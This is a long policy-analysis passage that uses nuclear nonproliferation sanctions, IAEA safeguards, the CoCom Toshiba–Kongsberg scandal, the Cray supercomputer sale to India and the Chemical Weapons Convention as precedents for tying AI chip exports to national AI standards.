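Congress also passed laws that cut off aid to countries seeking the means to make nuclear weapons. Each law is known by the name of the senator who sponsored it.

| Amendment | Event that sets off the penalty | Penalty | How a president could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington, 1976 | Trade in enrichment technology without full-scope safeguards | End of most economic and military aid | By certifying that vital US interests were at stake and that the country had given reliable assurances |
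| Glenn, 1977 | Trade in reprocessing technology, or a nuclear explosion by a state outside the five | End of most economic and military aid; Congress added wider penalties for explosions in 1994 | By waiver in some cases; only a 30-day delay after an explosion under the 1994 rules |
| Pressler, 1985 | President cannot certify that Pakistan has no nuclear device | End of aid and arms sales to Pakistan | By certifying each year |

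An automatic penalty is meant to solve the credibility problem described earlier, in which a sender regrets its threat when it has to carry it out. If the law requires the cutoff, the target has less reason to hope that the president will put other priorities first. But a law with a waiver leaves the target some of that hope, and Congress can always write a new waiver.

### South Korea and Taiwan

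South Korea began a secret weapons program in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned in 1975 that the purchase would endanger financing for South Korea's next power reactor and its whole security relationship with the United States. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, pressed it to ratify the NPT, and South Korea did so that April. It canceled the purchase of the French plant in January 1976.

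Taiwan had a large research reactor from Canada and was trying to acquire reprocessing technology. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 not to reprocess fuel and then had to dismantle some of its facilities. It resumed sensitive work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. Washington used his information to make Taiwan shut down the reactor and end the program.

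Both governments depended on the United States for reactor fuel and for defense against a hostile neighbor. In the earlier inequality, V was enormous and s was small, because no other country could replace American protection. *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the outcome to American dominance of commercial nuclear energy in the 1970s. This explanation is incomplete because Washington was also threatening the alliance. These cases therefore can't show how much the threat to nuclear supply would have achieved alone, and a government that threatens to withhold only chips would have less to bargain with.

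Taiwan's second attempt also fits the theory poorly. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, Julia Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed the American threats but continued because it feared the United States would abandon it anyway, or because it thought it could hide the work. The United States ended its defense treaty with Taiwan at the end of 1979. A country that expects to lose its protector even if it complies has less reason to give up a weapon that might replace that protection. An informant eventually exposed the work by reporting what the inspectors had not been shown.

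### India and the fuel for Tarapur

Under a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, India. India promised to use only American fuel there and accepted inspections at the site. The 1978 act required inspections at India's other facilities too. India refused and accused the United States of changing the agreement after signing it.

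In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license two fuel shipments to India's Tarapur plant. President Jimmy Carter approved them anyway, hoping to protect relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The House voted to block him, but the Senate allowed the shipments by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the US and India settled the dispute by letting France take over as supplier. Inspections at Tarapur continued, and India did not have to open its other sites to inspectors.

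France stopped supplying the fuel after it too adopted the full-scope condition. China, which was not yet in the Suppliers Group, then sold fuel to India, and Russia did so in 2001 over the objections of other members. India could therefore replace nearly all the fuel that Washington withheld, so s was close to 1 for this good.

India would probably have refused full-scope safeguards even without the French fuel, because they would have closed off its weapons option, which Indian leaders valued far more than the electricity from two reactors. The wider embargo did more harm. India had to develop its own reactors with little foreign help, and by the mid-2000s a shortage of domestic uranium was forcing many of them to run well below capacity.

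### Pakistan and the cost of competing aims

The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1977 over its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. France withdrew from the sale in 1978, and American aid resumed. But Pakistan was also building an enrichment plant with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter form. When American officials concluded that the plant was real, Carter cut off aid again in April 1979 under the Symington amendment.

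Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and Washington needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress let President Reagan waive the Symington penalty for six years, and the administration offered Pakistan a $3.2 billion aid package. After the Pressler amendment passed, presidents certified every year through 1989 that Pakistan had no nuclear device. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush declined to make the certification. Aid stopped, and the United States withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already paid for.

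The delay was crucial because Pakistan could expect American money while it enriched uranium during the 1980s, so p, the chance of punishment, was very low. By 1990 the penalty applied to a capability Pakistan already had, and a government loses more by giving up a finished weapon than by never starting one.

Andrew Coe, another reviewer in the roundtable, uses this case to defend rewards. Miller considers them less effective than sanctions, partly because American aid did not stop Pakistan's nuclear program. Coe replies that Pakistan expected the aid whether or not it ended the program, so the case shows only that an unconditional reward fails. Likewise, a chip deal gives a country no reason to adopt a standard if it would receive the chips anyway.

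India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which automatically triggered the Glenn penalties. Congress began authorizing waivers within months. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and President George W. Bush lifted most of the remaining penalties on both countries.

### The 2008 exemption for India

In 2005 President George W. Bush and Indian Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade. Congress changed US law to allow it the next year, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement that importing countries place all their nuclear facilities under international safeguards. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, place 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent safeguards and tighten its export controls. It also repeated its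 promise not to test nuclear weapons, but did not make that promise legally binding.

Supporters argued that the old condition had failed for 30 years, and that inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting a handful. They also wanted India as a partner against a rising China. Critics replied that imported fuel would let India save its own uranium for weapons, and that other governments would learn to hold out for better terms. China later supplied more reactors to Pakistan, which had no exemption, and said that an earlier contract covered them.

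The exemption did put more reactors under inspection, as its supporters said, but it also turned a general rule into one that a large and useful country could negotiate its way around. Suppliers that sell chips only to buyers that meet an AI standard will come under the same pressure from any buyer they want as an ally.

### Miller's study of nonproliferation sanctions

The penalties have a mixed record if judged by these cases alone. Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that such lists leave out the policy's main successes. He asked whether countries that depended more on the United States, economically and for security, became less likely to start weapons programs once Congress had made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s. He analyzed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, assembled a new data set of US nonproliferation sanctions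 and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

Sanctions rarely stopped a nuclear program already under way, but Miller found that the threat of sanctions deterred dependent states from starting one. His later book counts three successes in 22 attempts to stop an existing program. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries began programs between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple have since.

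The low success rate is partly a selection effect. Governments that would suffer most from sanctions tend not to start a weapons program, so they never appear on the list. Those that do start one either depend less on the United States or want the bomb more, and they have usually taken the likely penalty into account.

In an example with invented numbers, 20 governments are considering nuclear weapons. Fourteen depend heavily on the country threatening sanctions and decide not to start a weapons program. The other six start programs, and sanctions stop one of them. The recorded success rate is one in six, although the policy has kept 15 of the 20 governments from getting the bomb.

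Sanctions can change a government's mind if it has underestimated how likely or how severe they will be. South Korea and Taiwan fit this account because both began their nuclear weapons programs before Congress had passed its penalties, so they could reasonably have expected to escape punishment.

It is hard to tell a government deterred by sanctions from one that never wanted the bomb. Miller's comparison helps because a lack of interest would not explain why dependence mattered more after the threat became credible. But at about the same time, the NPT came into force (1970) and the main suppliers started coordinating (1975). Miller took account of whether each country had joined the treaty and found a similar pattern. Matthew Fuhrmann, who reviewed the book for the roundtable, answers that the treaty may also have influenced countries that had not joined.

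Jayita Sarkar, a historian in the same roundtable, thinks American policy looks much less effective if one examines suppliers as well as buyers, because the United States struggled to control nuclear trade in the 1970s and 1980s. Coe emphasizes that the Soviet Union also wanted to prevent proliferation, so the United States had help that it might not get in a dispute over AI. These objections make it hard to say how large the effect of sanctions was. They weaken the selection argument less, since it applies to any threat a target can anticipate.

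Miller's finding also depends on a target keeping the benefits of compliance. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Miller (2019) recommended making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, and putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter 2023) adds that potential proliferators have less reason to trust American deals as US politics becomes more polarized.

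### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear center at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, including work in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Miller estimates that Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic nuclear weapon.

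American intelligence had been looking for a weapons program built around a reactor, but Iraq was pursuing uranium enrichment, which doesn't require one. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons program in Iraq and judged that the country would need a substantial foreign reactor soon to be able to build a bomb by the 1990s.

The inspectors' accounts could balance because they had never included the secret material. According to the IAEA (2013), its duty is to verify that a state's declaration is correct and complete. Counting can show that the declaration is correct, but to judge whether it is complete, inspectors have to look for what the state has not declared.

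Careful measurement can sometimes help inspectors detect a false declaration. In 1992 inspectors took samples at North Korea's reprocessing plant and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA asked to visit two more sites, and North Korea refused.

The IAEA cites both countries as the reason for its Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must describe activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts, as well as uranium mining and related research. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. They can then check whether the state's imports, research and factories are consistent with each other.

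The protocol is voluntary. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024* (2025). Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reports that 182 states had full-scope agreements and 137 of those also had the protocol. For 75 of the 137, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. It had not finished checking for undeclared activity in 61 others and could vouch only for what they had declared.

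A determined state can still obstruct inspections. Roughly two decades after the program ended, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a structured, undeclared nuclear program until the early 2000s. It could not determine whether material from three secret locations was still outside safeguards.

### Can inspectors detect violations as easily with chips?

Several proposals for AI copy parts of the nuclear regime (see "Proposals to tie access to AI chips to a country's AI rules"). The comparison is encouraging as far as counting goes, and a large data center is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity. Miller argues that nuclear trade makes secret weapons work easier to detect, since foreign contracts and visible facilities give intelligence agencies places to look. Chip sales and cloud contracts could also give them places to look for secret AI work.

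Nuclear safeguards rely on accounting for material, which would reveal less about how AI chips are used. An inspector who finds all the declared uranium in its containers knows that none of it is in a bomb, but one who finds every declared chip in its rack still doesn't know whether the chips have run a prohibited training job. Inspectors can also detect traces of nuclear work by swabbing surfaces months later, while a finished computation may leave no trace once the operator has deleted the records.

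In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out that only specialists handle nuclear inputs, whereas ordinary people use AI on ordinary devices. This difference matters most for rules on releasing or using models, because a rule limited to the largest training runs would involve far fewer sites.

### Substitutes and suppliers

Scott Kemp's research, which Miller cites, suggests that even a country with modest technical skills could build centrifuges itself and easily conceal them. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so without being noticed. The best AI chips give exporting countries more leverage than centrifuges do, because building a competitive chip industry takes far more money and expertise, and no small country could do it in secret.

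An AI developer that cannot buy advanced chips can instead use weaker chips in larger numbers, adopt more efficient algorithms or start from someone else's published model. Withholding chips from a country would therefore limit how much AI it can train and run, but might not keep it from obtaining a dangerous model. By contrast, a country that withdraws from nuclear trade still has to produce all its bomb material itself.

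Growth in the number of nuclear suppliers has weakened American leverage. Anderson and colleagues quote figures showing that the United States supplied four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while China and Russia together supplied 19. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* describes a 2009 agreement in which the United Arab Emirates gave up making nuclear fuel. In 2014, Vietnam offered only a nonbinding statement that it would not enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell it reactors on easier terms.

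AI chips have fewer top suppliers than reactors do today, but CNAS argues that Washington cannot control the supply alone. Any other government with authority over a key supplier could undercut a standard or help enforce it. The nuclear suppliers took 14 years after their first guidelines to adopt the full-scope condition, even though Moscow and Washington both wanted to stop proliferation.

### How clear the standard is, and who has to follow it

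A supplier that requires full-scope safeguards only has to check whether the buyer has an agreement in force that covers all its nuclear material. The agreements follow a common model, material is measured in kilograms, and an international agency collects the evidence. AI has no equivalent model agreement or agency, and researchers still disagree about how test scores relate to danger. If a supplier demanded "safe development," the buyer would not know how to meet the demand.

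Nuclear safeguards developed in stages. Governments agreed on basic accounting for nuclear material in the early 1970s but did not add a general method for finding undeclared nuclear work until 1997. An AI regime could similarly begin with something measurable, such as declarations of large chip clusters, and add rules on testing as the science improves. The risk is that governments would treat balanced chip accounts as proof of safety, much as Iraq's balanced nuclear accounts reassured them.

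Safeguards verify only that a country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons, not that it runs its reactors safely. Countries report to one another on reactor safety under a separate 1994 convention, which has no compulsory inspections. The nuclear regime combines the two aims that this reference keeps apart, because the standard it asks buyers to adopt is itself a promise to forgo a capability. It is therefore a closer precedent for a rule against training certain models than for a rule on how carefully to train them.

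The treaty exempts the five nuclear-weapon states from the inspections it requires of all other members. In 1967 the United States helped persuade West Germany and Japan to accept the treaty by offering to open its civilian facilities, but not its military sites, to the IAEA. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that IAEA monitoring applies mostly to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive. They find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The companies that train the most capable AI models are mostly in the United States and China, which have the least experience of accepting such inspections.

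## CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg case

In the early 1980s, a Japanese company and a Norwegian one sold a Soviet shipyard advanced machines for cutting ship propellers, although both governments had agreed to prevent such sales. Both were members of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom was meant to deny the Soviet bloc a capability. This could work only if every ally enforced the same restrictions, so Washington also had to get other states to adopt a standard for export controls.

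### How CoCom worked

CoCom was a "gentlemen's agreement" that was not based on a treaty (Wrubel 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*). In 1984 its 15 members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland and Spain. They kept three lists of restricted goods, covering nuclear items, weapons, and industrial goods with military uses. The lists were secret, but exporters could infer much of their content from the members' national rules.

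A member that wanted to sell a sensitive item to the Soviet Union had to ask for an exception, which any other member could block. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies.

The committee had about a dozen permanent staff and an annual budget of roughly $500,000. It had no inspectors and could not punish a member. Each government licensed exports and prosecuted violators under its own law, as Japan and the Netherlands do today with chipmaking equipment. Each government also decided whether to tell the committee about a sale.

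In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused at first, then changed its mind because the Soviets could get similar presses from France. French companies had exported theirs without asking CoCom. CoCom rejected the American request because France had never admitted its own sales. Wrubel writes that the United States generally overlooked its allies' evasions, fearing that pressure would break up the committee.

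### What the companies sold and what they declared

The Soviet trade agency Tekmashimport approached a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, which put it in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation. The Soviets wanted milling machines, which cut metal into shape, guided by computers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned weapons manufacturer.

CoCom's limit was based on the number of axes, the separate directions in which a machine can move or turn its tool or the metal. A machine that controls many axes at once can cut the complicated curves of a propeller blade. CoCom let companies sell the Soviet Union computers that controlled two axes at once. Wicken (1988) writes in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a Norwegian study of the affair, that the Soviets insisted on equipment above the limit and both companies agreed to supply it.

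The details below come from Wicken and from King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

| Contract | What the companies declared | What they shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine, 1981, four machines, $17.4 million | A two-axis model for an electric power utility in Leningrad | Nine-axis propeller milling machines, two storeys high |
| Kongsberg, 1981, about $2 million | Controllers for two axes | Controllers for nine axes |
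| Toshiba Machine, 1983, four machines, $10.7 million | Drilling machines | Five-axis propeller milling machines |

Toshiba Machine had turned down a similar Soviet request in the mid-1970s, and a rival then got the business, according to an inquiry that its parent company commissioned (reported in Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*). Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy. Wicken adds that many European engineers saw the CoCom rules as a way to protect American industry, so they felt little obligation to obey them.

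### Why nobody caught the sale

Customs officers in both countries checked the companies' papers but had no means of checking the machines. The Japanese trade ministry approved a model that did not appear in Toshiba's sales brochures, and no official noticed when the company shipped a different one. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to inspect their purchases. The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri later reported that a ministry official had written a memo advising Toshiba Machine on how to get around the rules.

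Norway had six officials overseeing export licenses, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. Early in 1987, after an American warning, Norway's trade ministry reviewed Kongsberg's export applications and found no sign of a violation. The false documents were consistent with one another, so checking them again could not reveal the fraud. An engineer who examined the machine before it left could have detected the fraud by counting the axes. The laboratory tests in the January 2026 US rule on chip sales to China address this weakness of relying on documents.

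Hitori Kumagai, Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow, exposed the sale in a letter to CoCom in December 1985. He had lost his job and had allegedly threatened to reveal the sale unless Toshiba paid him. Pentagon officials said instead that they had worked out what happened from a series of clues. According to King's College London, there may have been more than one route to the discovery. By the time the sale was discovered, the shipyard had been using the first machines for about two years.

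The governments also responded slowly. Wicken reports that Japan began a full investigation only after Pentagon officials had flown to Tokyo in December 1986 and Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, had contacted his Japanese counterpart. American officials told Norway about Kongsberg in January 1987, and Norwegian police began investigating in March. Norway's defense minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, explained that earlier American allegations against Norwegian companies had not held up, which made this one less credible.

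Once the police had access to Kongsberg's files, they found that the company had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987. Most of these systems controlled three axes, only one more than the rules allowed.

Bown (2023) writes in *The Return of Export Controls* that Kongsberg had also been working with machine tool companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain since the early 1970s to sell the Soviets potentially dangerous equipment. Investigations in those countries uncovered more offenses.

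A buyer that can approach suppliers in several countries needs only one government's checks to fail. Suppose five countries make a machine, and each has an 80 percent chance of stopping an illegal sale. If the buyer tries all five and the chances are independent, at least one sale gets through 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Even if four had perfect checks, the buyer would still succeed 20 percent of the time through the fifth. Chip controls that depend on Malaysia, Singapore and dozens of other countries have the same weakness.

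### What the machines did for Soviet submarines

Western navies tracked Soviet submarines mainly by listening for them. An American spy ring led by John Walker, a former Navy officer, had told Moscow how well this worked, and the Soviet Navy set out to make its submarines quieter. American politicians claimed that the Toshiba machines had cut submarine noise to a twentieth of its former level. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the US would have to spend $25–30 billion to catch up. King's College London found estimates of the damage ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be of much use.

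Wicken gives several reasons to doubt the largest claims. US naval intelligence dated the Soviet improvement from the Victor III submarines, which entered service in the late 1970s, before Toshiba delivered anything. The newer submarines also had better hulls, coatings and power plants, and Wicken infers from public statements that machinery made more noise than propellers. American and Norwegian experts apparently agreed that Soviet workers could already finish a quiet propeller by hand, much as American workers still did. It also became unclear which machines had made submarine propellers. Wrubel cites a report that US officials had come to suspect that the five-axis machines had made them, and to think that the shipyard used the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers.

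However, the machines could make good propellers much faster than people could, which mattered for a fleet of around 300 submarines. Norwegian officials considered this the real military damage. Theirs is the most plausible account, but the noise measurements needed to test it were secret, and Wicken worked from public sources.

### The American penalties

US export law did not apply to the machines because they contained no American goods or technology. "Our law does not reach to Japan," a speaker at the Heritage Foundation said at the time. The foreign direct product rule now extends US controls to some foreign-made chips, but in 1987 Congress had to use access to the American market as leverage instead.

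Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. In June 1987 the Senate rejected a permanent ban on all Toshiba and Kongsberg sales by 78 votes to 19, then approved a ban of two to five years that would have covered their parent companies too.

The law that Congress passed in August 1988 was milder. According to the United States Code's *Multilateral export control violations* (2012), Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary were barred from selling anything in the United States for three years. Their parent companies lost only government contracts, with exceptions, so Toshiba could still sell televisions and computers to the American public. Congress separately stopped shops on military bases from stocking Toshiba products, but later exempted microwave ovens assembled in the United States.

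The act also set a penalty for future cases. A foreign company that broke its own country's CoCom rules, and so substantially improved important Soviet military technology, would lose access to the American market and government contracts for two to five years. The penalty extended to its parent company unless the parent had not knowingly broken the rules and its government had an effective export control system. The text in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* defines such a system by five features:

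- penalties strong enough to deter violations
- license reviewers with technical expertise
- trained enforcement officers
- documents that track goods after they leave
- arrangements for sharing information about violations with other governments

By rewarding good verification, this exemption gave a large Japanese company with a careless subsidiary a reason to want its government to check exports properly. The provision is still in the US Code, though it refers to a committee that disbanded in 1994. The Commerce Department's November 2026 warning to countries that tolerate evasion of chip export controls is much vaguer about what a government has to do to avoid punishment.

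### Whether the threat or the penalty changed the allies' laws

Japan and Norway acted a year before Congress passed the penalties. In May 1987 Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more. By August the Japanese government was raising the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five and the longest export ban from one year to three. It also created a council to review sensitive sales and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Nearly three years after the scandal, the National Academies judged Japan's controls far more rigorous than ever before.

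Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information to the licensing authorities. It proposed a law that would let prosecutors bring cases for ten years after an offense instead of two, and would extend export controls to services and technology. It also planned to increase its licensing staff by about 50 percent and make random checks inside companies.

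The reforms came before the penalties of 1988, so the penalties can't have caused them. The threat of penalties probably did much to bring them about, because both governments had reacted slowly until senior American officials pressed them, and Kongsberg hoped to keep a contract to supply missiles to the US Navy. This fits Daniel Drezner's point that a successful threat often works before anyone imposes a sanction.

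Japan and Norway had other reasons to comply. The scandal embarrassed both governments at home, and Soviet submarines operated near both countries' coasts, so better controls also served their own security. In terms of the earlier inequality, the burden of complying was small. A government that thinks an American standard for AI development would hold back its own industry would need stronger pressure to comply.

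### What it cost to punish an ally

The Toshiba Corporation sold about $2.3 billion of goods a year in the United States, roughly 80 times the value of its subsidiary's two Soviet contracts. A full ban on those sales would have been a powerful deterrent, but much of the harm would have fallen on American companies. IBM, General Electric, Motorola and others lobbied against it. Toshiba was the only source of a printer for Apple's desktop publishing system, and it employed about 4,000 Americans.

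President Reagan's administration opposed the sanctions too. It feared that other countries would retaliate, and that allies would be less willing to take part in CoCom if Washington alone decided who had broken the rules. A related proposal would have required the US to restrict technology and military aid to any member whose controls it judged inadequate. A US government paper in the CIA's archive called that proposal "counterproductive". The Navy also needed Norway and Japan, since its war plan depended on hunting Soviet submarines in the waters around them.

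These costs explain why the final penalties spared most of Toshiba's American business. They also weakened the threat of future penalties, because other companies could see that Congress had retreated once American firms complained.

Wrubel argued that the US should first let Japan and Norway punish the offenders under their own laws, and impose sanctions only if their penalties were weaker than American ones would have been. That would have given an ally a clear way to avoid sanctions. Congress instead penalized companies whose governments had already done much of what Washington wanted, which gives the next government less reason to cooperate early. Still, without a visible penalty, other exporters might have concluded that a resignation and an apology were enough.

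The American demand was harder to interpret because its supporters had different motives. Wicken describes a coalition in Congress in which some wanted strict export controls, some wanted Japan to open its market, and others wanted protection from Japanese imports. Better export controls would have satisfied only those who wanted strict controls.

### A supercomputer under guard in Delhi

While Congress was debating Toshiba, the Reagan administration was negotiating a sale in which the buyer would accept supervision after delivery. India wanted a supercomputer from the American company Cray to forecast the monsoon. The machine could also help design nuclear weapons, and some American officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. Talks were deadlocked for a year before negotiators tentatively agreed on safeguards in December 1986, according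 to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

India had asked for the two-processor XMP-24. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that India settled in October 1987 for the single-processor XMP-14, at $20 million. An Indian minister told parliament that the two models used identical processors and that the smaller one met India's needs (Rajya Sabha (1987)). The machine went into service at the national weather forecasting center in Delhi in March 1989.

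The US sold India a Cray supercomputer for weather and agricultural research under strict conditions, and kept it under direct American security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). Cray maintained the machine. In 1992 the Times of India complained that aeronautical engineers had been turned away when they wanted to run urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reports that Cray cited this as proof that the safeguards worked. Cray had an interest in saying so, but the newspaper had no obvious reason to make the safeguards look good. Guarding one computer in one building, with a narrow list of permitted uses, was easier than monitoring AI chips would be.

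A second sale, of a $10 million machine that Cray built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, also failed. American officials argued for two years over how to keep the machine from being used for weapons work, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then India had its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, widely available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. A Param cost $350,000, and its 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany.

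Cray's spokeswoman blamed Washington for creating a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against nuclear proliferation, thought the Param showed that the policy had worked, because India had to build its own computer and the result was still far less powerful than Cray's best.

The denials gave India a strong reason to fund the program, but they can't be the only cause. India set up the Param's developer in 1988, after Washington had refused the XMP-24 but before the Bangalore dispute, so the dispute can't have started the work. India also had a long-standing policy of technological self-reliance, and engineers in many countries were learning to build fast computers from cheap parts. Another Indian laboratory had built a parallel computer, Flosolver, which its designers said matched the Delhi Cray's power at a fortieth of the cost (Down To Earth, *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice*, 1994).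 Because such parts were on open sale, India would probably have built its own machines eventually, but the denials sped up the work.

Indian buyers still considered American computers. Cray returned to the market in 1996, after the US had relaxed its restrictions, and later competed with the Param's developer to replace the old machine in Delhi, as Business Standard reported. But no Americans guarded the Param machines, and India could use them for nuclear work or sell them to any country. By delaying the Bangalore sale, the US had therefore lost the chance to supervise a second machine.

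## Treaties that restrict trade with outsiders: chemical weapons and the ozone layer

After the Toshiba sale came to light, Congress argued for more than a year about how to punish the companies. Two treaties set some trade restrictions in advance, by limiting what members may trade with countries that have not joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 29, 1997, bans chemical weapons. It has 193 members, and Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few states outside it. The Montreal Protocol, in force since January 1989, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

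Both treaties restrict trade with states that have not joined, but they deal very differently with states that join and then break the rules.

### The three schedules and trade with non-members

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. The table follows Rautenbach and Kumar's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty.

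| Schedule | Examples | Civilian use | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Little or none | Banned since April 29, 1997 |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), DMMP (flame retardant) | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Banned since April 29, 2000; buyers needed a certificate before that |
| 3 | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics, cement) | Often in large commercial quantities | Exports allowed with a certificate |

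Even members can trade Schedule 1 chemicals with one another only for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the shipment, and the buyer may not pass the chemical on to a third country.

Before buyers in a non-member country can buy a Schedule 3 chemical, their government must certify that they will use it only for permitted purposes and will not resell it. The certificate lists the quantities, the end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. The OPCW has to rely on this self-report because it has no right to carry out routine inspections in non-member countries.

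The strictest bans therefore cover the chemicals that a peaceful economy needs least. A non-member can still buy the industrial chemicals it uses in bulk, so V, the value of the supply it loses, is fairly small.

### National laws, declarations and routine inspections

Each member must pass laws that bind people and companies to the treaty's bans, and set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. Britain's authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes how the authority handles declarations, inspections and licenses.

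By July 2023, 128 members had laws covering all the basic measures, 33 had laws covering some and 32 had none, according to the OPCW (2024). Nearly every member had named a national authority, which is much easier than passing a criminal law. Many of the countries without laws have little chemical industry, so legislators may see no urgency. These countries also face no trade penalty, because a member that has passed no law can still buy Schedule 2 chemicals.

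Members declare their chemical industries every year. They must list any plant that handles more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne of a Schedule 2 chemical a year, depending on the chemical. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors can visit plants that handle more than ten times those amounts. The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice, and a visit can last up to 96 hours. Inspectors read the plant's records to check that production matches the declaration and that nobody has diverted the chemical. They also take samples to look for undeclared chemicals from any of the schedules.

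The OPCW also inspects large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons. It planned 200 industry inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, down from 241 before the pandemic. At that rate, inspectors would visit each of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection about once every 25 years on average, though they visit the riskiest sites much more often. Inspectors had made 3,518 visits to chemical weapons sites by the end of August 2025, according to UNIDIR (2026), a UN research institute on disarmament. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, so industry is now a larger share of the work.

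Trade reports give the OPCW a second way to check declarations. If one country reports exporting 500 tonnes of a chemical to another, which reports importing 420, the OPCW writes to both. Rautenbach and Kumar call such mismatches a long-standing problem and give mostly innocent explanations, such as clerical errors, shipments that cross the new year and different ways of counting mixtures. In 2008 members had to agree on what "import" and "export" meant for these reports. A register of AI chips would probably produce similar discrepancies, and officials would need staff to investigate them before accusing anyone of smuggling.

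### How US law limits the inspectors

A member can accept inspections in the treaty and then restrict them in its own law. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) contains several limits of this kind:

- The president can refuse any inspection that may threaten US national security interests.
- Nobody may send a sample collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory.
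- Companies don't have to report, or accept routine inspections for, a product that contains less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical.

The president's power to refuse inspections is the most serious provision, because the convention gives no member a general right to turn inspectors away. That power is still in the US Code. American officials would surely call it a loophole if Iran or Russia passed the same provision.

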